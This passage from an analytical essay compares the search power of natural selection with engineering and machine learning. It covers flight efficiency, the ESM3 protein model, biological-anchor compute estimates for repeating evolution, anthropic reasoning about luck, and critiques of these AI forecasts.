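The butterfly's large lead in distance per unit of energy mostly reflects its weight of about half a gram. *Flights of wonder*, a post by the study's editor, estimates that a monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. When mass is taken into account, the 747 does better than the butterfly but still worse than the albatross, by a factor of two to eight according to the original version of the study, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight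 designs relative to natural ones?* (2020).

AI Impacts later added the Zephyr, an unmanned solar aircraft, and wrongly concluded that engineers now led by two orders of magnitude on the measure that includes mass. Its *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres of a 1,500-hour flight by the energy in one full battery. But the aircraft runs entirely on sunlight, as Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* confirms, and recharges its battery every day. By this method, a flight twice as long would have scored twice as high. If the aircraft used one full charge per day, its score falls to 1.8, close to the albatross's. This estimate is rough because the battery may not empty every night and the solar cells also power the motors directly by day.

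Engineers lead evolution by orders of magnitude in size. The 747 in the table weighs about 30,000 times as much as the albatross and flies much faster. Engineers also lead in capturing light. The Zephyr's solar cells convert roughly a quarter of the sunlight at its altitude into electricity, delivering more than 350 watts per square metre, while plants store at most a few per cent of the sunlight they receive. However, a plant makes sugar it can keep for months, whereas a solar cell makes electricity.

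Organisms are still far ahead of machines in manufacture and repair. An albatross grows from an egg, finds its own food, heals small injuries and reproduces, while a 747 needs factories, mechanics and an oil industry. EvolutionaryScale points out that every cell contains thousands to millions of ribosomes, which build proteins to atomic precision from coded instructions. No human factory does anything similar from such simple raw materials.

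The speed of a search depends on how long it took as well as what it found. Engineers raised flight efficiency, on the measure that includes mass, about fifteenfold between the Wright Flyer of 1903 and the 747-400 of the late 1980s. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years. But neither process optimized for this measure. AI Impacts notes that an albatross's body has many functions besides efficient flight, and that airlines care about speed and cost. It considers its figures weak evidence of what either process could achieve.

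### Inherited information

ESM3 learned what working proteins look like from billions of sequences that natural selection had already tested, so crediting the model with 500 million years of search gives it credit for some of the search that evolution did.

Hayes and colleagues' safety precautions incidentally tested how much the model depends on these sequences. Before releasing a small version to the public, they removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, mainly viral proteins and proteins from dangerous organisms. They compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered data with the same amount of computing. The filtered model was much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but about as good for other proteins. So the model's accuracy on a family of proteins came largely from training on similar ones, and much less from general knowledge of chemistry.

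The fluorescent protein depended on earlier work in other ways too. The seven amino acids in the prompt were there because biologists had discovered what they do. The ranking program gave higher scores to candidates that resembled 71 natural GFPs. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* says that ESM3's designs are often biased towards known protein families.

Guided directed evolution also depends on what models learn from natural proteins. In *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models*, Hie, Shanker and colleagues (2023) improved antibodies using mutations that the models rated as plausible given the proteins found in nature. They gave the models no information about the antibodies' targets. In *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment*, Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) attribute their method's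 efficiency partly to what the model has learned from natural sequences.

The objection also applies outside biology. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and Kenyon's graduate student has textbooks as well as an evolved brain. Aircraft designers still borrow ideas from birds. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Next generation drones dynamic soaring* describes a $700,000 grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop drones that use the wind as albatrosses do.

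Natural selection also builds on inherited information. Fluorescence doesn't have to evolve again in each generation of coral, because corals inherit a working gene from their parents. But apart from rare gene transfers between species, corals can build only on changes inherited from their own ancestors, not on improvements that evolved in jellyfish. ESM3 can combine what it has learned from jellyfish proteins, coral proteins and billions of others in a single design.

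This ability to reuse other searchers' results is a real advantage, even if engineers gained it with little effort. A team that needs a better enzyme today already has the databases and the trained models. Training ESM3 took 10²⁴ FLOP, but it only had to be done once, and the model can then help with any number of proteins. Judging the team's speed as if it had to start from random chemicals would be artificial.

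### With the inheritance and without it

Engineers can use everything that evolution and people have already produced, so how fast machines can search with that help matters more for predicting what engineers will achieve. How fast machines could search without it matters to the claim that natural selection is a slow method.

Traditional directed evolution of proteins needs thousands to millions of variants, while methods guided by trained models have produced useful gains with dozens or hundreds. Depending on the protein, that is roughly ten to tens of thousands of times fewer tests, not counting the computing used to train the models. This reduction applies to proteins that resemble natural ones. Similarity to natural proteins is a much poorer guide when the desired function is one that nothing in nature performs.

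Evidence about how well machines can design without inheriting evolved designs comes from other fields. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. But it had the exact rules and could play millions of games against itself on a computer. A protein designer has no equally quick and exact way to check whether a protein works, and has to make and test it.

The small language models that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch avoid part of this problem. Evolutionary search and gradient descent both learned from human-written text, so inherited information can't explain why gradient descent needed far less computing. Some of machine learning's speed must therefore come from gradient descent itself.

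No one has yet separated the two for proteins. Researchers could try by adapting the viral filter. They would remove all fluorescent proteins and their relatives from the training data, give the model only a description of the reaction that produces the glow, and count how many designs they have to test before one glows.

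## Estimates of the computing needed to repeat evolution's search

Even if engineers could reuse nothing that evolution produced, they could still simulate evolution on a computer, repeating the process that led to human intelligence. Forecasters have estimated how much computing this would take, because the figure might be an upper limit on the computing needed to build a machine as intelligent as a person.

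### The argument from evolution to AI

Moravec first made the argument in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people could fly, and he thought animal minds showed the same for intelligent machines. Chalmers gave a more formal version in 2010, concluding from evolution's success that people can probably build human-level AI before long.

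Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments. The argument from difficulty is that if a blind process found a design for intelligence, the design can't be extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method. This assumes that engineers are good at such problems, and evolution provides no evidence of that. The argument from computing is that once computers can carry out as much selection as nature did, a genetic algorithm should get similar results, even if the programmers never understand how intelligence works. This second argument requires an estimate of how much selection nature did. Both arguments also assume that evolution's success on Earth wasn't a fluke.

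### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate covers the last billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. It leaves out the earlier evolution of cell chemistry, which engineers don't have to repeat because they can run computers on electricity. The estimate counts neurons rather than animals because testing a candidate brain means running it.

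The estimate assumes that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Another factor of ten covers all other animals and brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans add little to the count, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

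Shulman and Bostrom then suppose that the program has to get through the billion years in one year, so it must run 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs depends on how much detail each neuron requires:

| Neuron model | FLOP per second for one neuron | Computer speed needed, FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
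| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron simulated in many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Their published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper end matches their factors, but the lower end is a thousand times too low, probably because of a mistake. Over a year, the published range is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, and correcting the lower end raises it to 3 × 10⁴¹.

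The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching the published range would take 100 to 188 years.

### Cotra's count of worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to something like 30%. One of her estimates multiplies three numbers:

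10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first number is the time since the earliest neurons, about 600 million years. This is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but the other factors are far less certain. The second is a typical number of animals alive at once. The third is the activity of a typical brain. Cotra uses the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm with about 7,500 connections between its neurons.

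Worms are typical because big brains are recent and rare. Today's seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, do nearly as much computing as all the nematodes. But for most of the 600 million years there were no people, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same.

With the very simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's factors give 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's total. Most of the difference arises because Shulman and Bostrom estimate that animal brains together perform 10²⁸ FLOP per second, while Cotra estimates 10²⁵. Cotra describes her numbers as rough guesses and says she spent less time on this estimate than on her others.

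She thinks it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. One reason is that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took only about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her count, the world's animals do that much computing in a hundredth of a second. The comparison shows that engineers can produce some skills with far less computing than evolution used. But AlphaStar learned a single game, and it started by imitating human players.

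### The distance from today's training runs

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure for evolution is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the largest run grew fivefold every year and efficiency did not improve, it would take about 20 years to close this gap.

Evolution is the basis for one of six estimates in Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that there is no single obvious answer to how much computing "trained" the human brain. The lifetime estimate starts from the computing one brain does while growing up. The genome estimate assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. The other three extrapolate from existing neural networks and differ in how long a model has to act before its performance can be judged, from seconds to years.

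| Estimate | FLOP | Years to reach at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | Already passed |
| Lifetime, adjusted for less efficient machines | 10²⁸ | 2 |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 6 |
| Genome-sized model | 3 × 10³³ | 10 |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 11 |
| Neural network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 16 |
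| Evolution, Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 21 to 35 |

The last column assumes fivefold yearly growth, which cannot continue for that long, so it is not a forecast. If hardware improves tenfold every 6.7 years, it contributes a factor of about 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 3.5 has to come from higher spending and longer runs, and over 20 years it multiplies to about a hundred billion. A run that costs $100 million today would then cost 10¹⁹ dollars, roughly a hundred thousand times the yearly output of the world economy. With better hardware alone, the gap would take 96 years to close.

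More efficient training methods would reduce the computing needed, but they would also change the question. Researchers measure these efficiency gains on models trained by gradient descent, and the gains wouldn't necessarily carry over to a simulation of worms in soil.

### What an engineer could leave out

Both estimates assume that an engineer would have to repeat everything that animal brains did, although natural selection was only partly selecting for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and that where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Competition between immune systems and parasites also drove much of the selection. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with a series of tests that get gradually harder.

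Many of evolution's trials are also wasted. The same lethal mutations keep appearing, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Each trial takes as long as an animal needs to grow up and breed, even if a short test would have shown that its brain worked poorly. Cotra adds that luck often decides which animals breed, and that population size depends on the food supply rather than on how many animals the search needs.

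MacKay's model gives a rough idea of how much computing smaller populations could save. A population of about √*G* gains information at nearly full speed in the model, and √*G* is about 77,000 for the six billion bits that a human genome can hold. Simulating 100,000 animals at a time instead of 10²¹, each with a brain as powerful as a human's, would take 10³⁶ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds, a hundred thousand times less than Cotra's total.

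The real saving could be much smaller. New designs depend on useful mutations, which take longer to appear in a small population. Evolution also tried out millions of species in parallel, and no one knows how many the search needed. Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating how much computing an engineer could save by avoiding nature's inefficiencies.

### What the brain counts leave out

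Neither estimate includes simulating bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to do. For Cotra's typical animal, this could be most of the computing. Simulating a nematode's brain takes 10,000 FLOP per second. If even a crude simulation of its body and a little soil takes a billion FLOP per second, the total rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP. For a brain as powerful as a human's, the same billion would add only one part in a million.

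Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated environment would have to be realistic. Programs already learn in simple games and in worlds made of mathematical symbols, and a world designed to reward reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature would. If every molecule did have to behave as it does in nature, they say, the simulation would need a hopelessly large amount of computing. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

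Cotra also leaves out the cells that came before neurons and the computing needed to simulate DNA, which for the simplest animals might exceed the computing needed to simulate their brains. To compensate, she doesn't lower her estimate to reflect the several ways she believes engineers could improve on evolution. Because of these omissions, her estimate isn't a strict upper limit, even if the improvements seem likely to reduce the computing by more than the omissions would add.

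### If Earth was lucky

A more fundamental problem with these estimates is that evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth only by extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so our existence may be no evidence about the odds.

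If only one planet in a million gets from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, repeating evolution's search reliably would require simulating about a million planets, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that you should favour possibilities in which more people exist. That favours tails by 100 to one before you learn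 your room number, so the two effects cancel out and heads and tails are equally likely.

Far more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no fossil evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom accept that it may seem objectionable to settle an empirical question almost without evidence. The assumption would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we initially gave that idea any chance of being true.

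Under the self-sampling assumption, the history of life on Earth is evidence about how much luck it takes to evolve intelligence. Any luck needed to produce humans must have occurred for us to be here, but we could have existed without other branches of life becoming intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal doesn't take much luck.

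The intelligence of octopuses doesn't show that the remaining steps to human intelligence are easy to evolve, because octopuses may think in a way that could never develop into human intelligence. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so they could have been very unlikely. Engineers don't need to repeat that step if artificial neurons capture what matters about real ones.

Dates provide further evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, where a hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and has perhaps 1.1 billion left, so the share of successful planets that finish this early is about

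(4.5/5.6)ⁿ.

This probability is roughly a fifth for seven steps, which is unremarkable, but about three in ten billion for a hundred. Earth's history therefore can't have depended on hundreds of separate lucky steps, and the same model suggests that at most one occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

But the dates don't show how unlikely any single step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's example of people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about those who succeed, every hard lock seems to have taken about the same time, even one that would normally take a million years. A single enormous stroke of luck would look the same in the fossil record as a moderate one. The evidence makes a large luck factor after the first nervous systems less likely but doesn't rule it out.

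### Yudkowsky's objection to biological yardsticks

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the whole approach. It presents imagined arguments with forecasters, starting with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated from the retina that a human brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers were that fast by then, but no one had built human-level AI.

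To explain why Moravec's forecast failed, Yudkowsky says the date of human-level AI depends on the computing available, how much people know about intelligence, and how much computing AI would take at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first but almost no information about the other two, and a large error in either is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky is confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind equal to a human's that uses fewer operations than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel much of what a fast processor could do in sequence with fewer operations. He also argues that brains use about half a million times more energy than physics requires, which he takes as a sign that their "software" is inefficient too. The point about speed is persuasive. The energy comparison is weaker evidence, because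 a brain could waste energy on each operation and still use few operations.

The objection weakens forecasts of a date more than it weakens an upper limit. If knowledge reduces the computing needed, repeating evolution is roughly what people who knew nothing about intelligence would need to do to build AI, and the actual requirement is somewhere below that. According to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and whose earlier essay is partly reprinted in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky himself reluctantly put the right yardstick for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. On Cotra's figures, that range spans about 17 orders of magnitude, or 24 years even if computing grew fivefold a year, which is too wide to give a useful date.

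### The genome as a program for learning

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to a different part of the comparison. Forecasters who use evolution as a yardstick compare training a model to natural selection, while Byrnes compares it to a single lifetime. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that specifies how a model learns, an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model, and evolution corresponds to the engineers who write the code.

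He gives two main reasons to expect people to design the learning method themselves. First, engineers have always copied nature this way. The Wright brothers, for example, studied birds and then designed their aeroplane themselves. Second, automated search works best for things that are complicated but quick to test, such as a program that recognises trucks, whereas learning methods follow fairly simple principles but can take weeks to test on a supercomputer.

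If Byrnes is right, the relevant amount of computing is closer to Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, which is 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. Training the protein model ESM3 took about that much, and the largest training run of 2025 took 500 times more. AI developers have therefore had a lifetime's worth of computing for some years, and this alone did not produce human-level AI. Byrnes thinks this is because no one had invented a good enough learning method.

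Cotra thinks the lifetime figure is too low, partly because existing methods need far more experience than people do. By her estimate, the language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit useful expectations, such as those about faces or solid objects, that a model has to learn.

Her genome estimate is closest to Byrnes's view, since it assumes a compact description that unfolds into a large brain. She doubts that researchers could design one soon. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, but a genome-sized model would need millions per parameter. She thinks designing one would require much more knowledge of how brains develop, or some equally effective invention.

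Even with an excellent learning method, a model might take a long time to train. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* considers ten copies of a model that each learn something different for an hour. If no one can merge what they learned into one model, running more copies on extra processors won't shorten training. A billion seconds of experience would then take a year even at 32 times human speed.

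Byrnes and the forecasters who rely on evolution disagree mainly about whether people can design the learning method or have to search for it. Training gave GPT-3 the ability to pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, although no one programmed that ability directly. Byrnes accepts that this automated search developed something like a learning algorithm, but doubts that this kind is enough for human-level AI. The search took only about 10²³ FLOP, so an automated search for a way of learning can take far less computing than evolution did, at least when it uses gradients and human writing.

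### Whether more information means more intelligence

Computing measures the effort of evolution's search. Phil Goetz argued in *Information theory and FOOM* (2009) that the information evolution gained, another possible measure of its progress, is a poor guide to gains in intelligence. ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive improvement in AI.) About 64% of the known kinds of domains, the reusable sections that make up proteins, had evolved before complex cells split from bacteria and their relatives some two billion years ago. Measured by new domains, evolution gained most of its information while every organism was a single cell, and its rate of gain then fell just as intelligence began to rise.

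Goetz concludes that each additional bit in a genome is worth more than the one before. With 51% of the information in human DNA, you could build a bacterium at best, and with 95 to 99% you could build a chimpanzee. He speculates that an AI could get enormously more out of existing scientific knowledge than people have. He calls some of his assumptions irresponsible and says the comparison between genomes and scientific knowledge is the weak point of the argument.

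His measurement also has problems. He assumes that protein domains contain almost all of a genome's information, but protein-coding DNA is only about 1% of the human genome, and the comparisons between mammals suggest that selection protects 8 to 12%, so most of the protected sequence lies elsewhere. A new arrangement of old parts can also be very informative. One commenter on the essay notes that a computer program with its pieces shuffled is as long as the original but does nothing useful. Another notes that differences in human intelligence seem to come from very many genes with tiny effects, which looks more like diminishing returns than an explosion.

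His more modest conclusion, that the value of information depends on what it is about and what it adds to, is better supported. The 13 trained parameters that improved the Qwen model's maths were useful only because billions of others were already in place. Similarly, a small genetic change to an ape's brain might matter more than millions of bits in a bacterium. Two searches that gain information at the same rate can therefore make very different progress towards intelligence.

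### How the forecasts have fared

Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by about 2010 was clearly too early. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that computing would grow tenfold every 6.7 years, which now looks too slow for AI. At that rate, the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP that the K computer could deliver in a year would become about 4 × 10²⁵ by 2025. The largest known training run that year used over ten times as much, because companies spent more. Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that repeating evolution is far out of reach still holds.

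Cotra's forecast also looks too slow. According to *Biological Anchors*, it put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says a central estimate in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

Alexander traces most of the error to a single number. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition. Epoch AI's later figures put the gain at about 200%. Together with the growth in computing, this meant that effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference of nearly 700 times over six years. With the newer figures, a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of about 2030. That is still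 a forecast, so it can't confirm that the original was wrong. (Alexander gives the evolution estimate as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.)

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but partly for the wrong reason. He expected a new approach to make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander argues that no such shift had happened by early 2026, and that the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky's even-odds bet on 2030, which *Biological Anchors* describes as not entirely serious, has not been settled.

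These estimates of computing don't use a figure for how many bits selection gains per generation, so they don't support any particular one. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is calculated from numbers of worms, seconds and operations, and would be the same if selection gained a hundredth of a bit per generation or 600. The disagreement over the one-bit limit is also small compared with the range of computing estimates. A completely full human genome would hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, 60 times Yudkowsky's total of 10⁸ bits for 100 million generations, while Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of computing differ by at least ten orders of magnitude.

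AI has improved quickly because companies bought more processors, researchers found more efficient ways to train networks, and the networks learned from what people had written. All of that could have happened however fast natural selection is.
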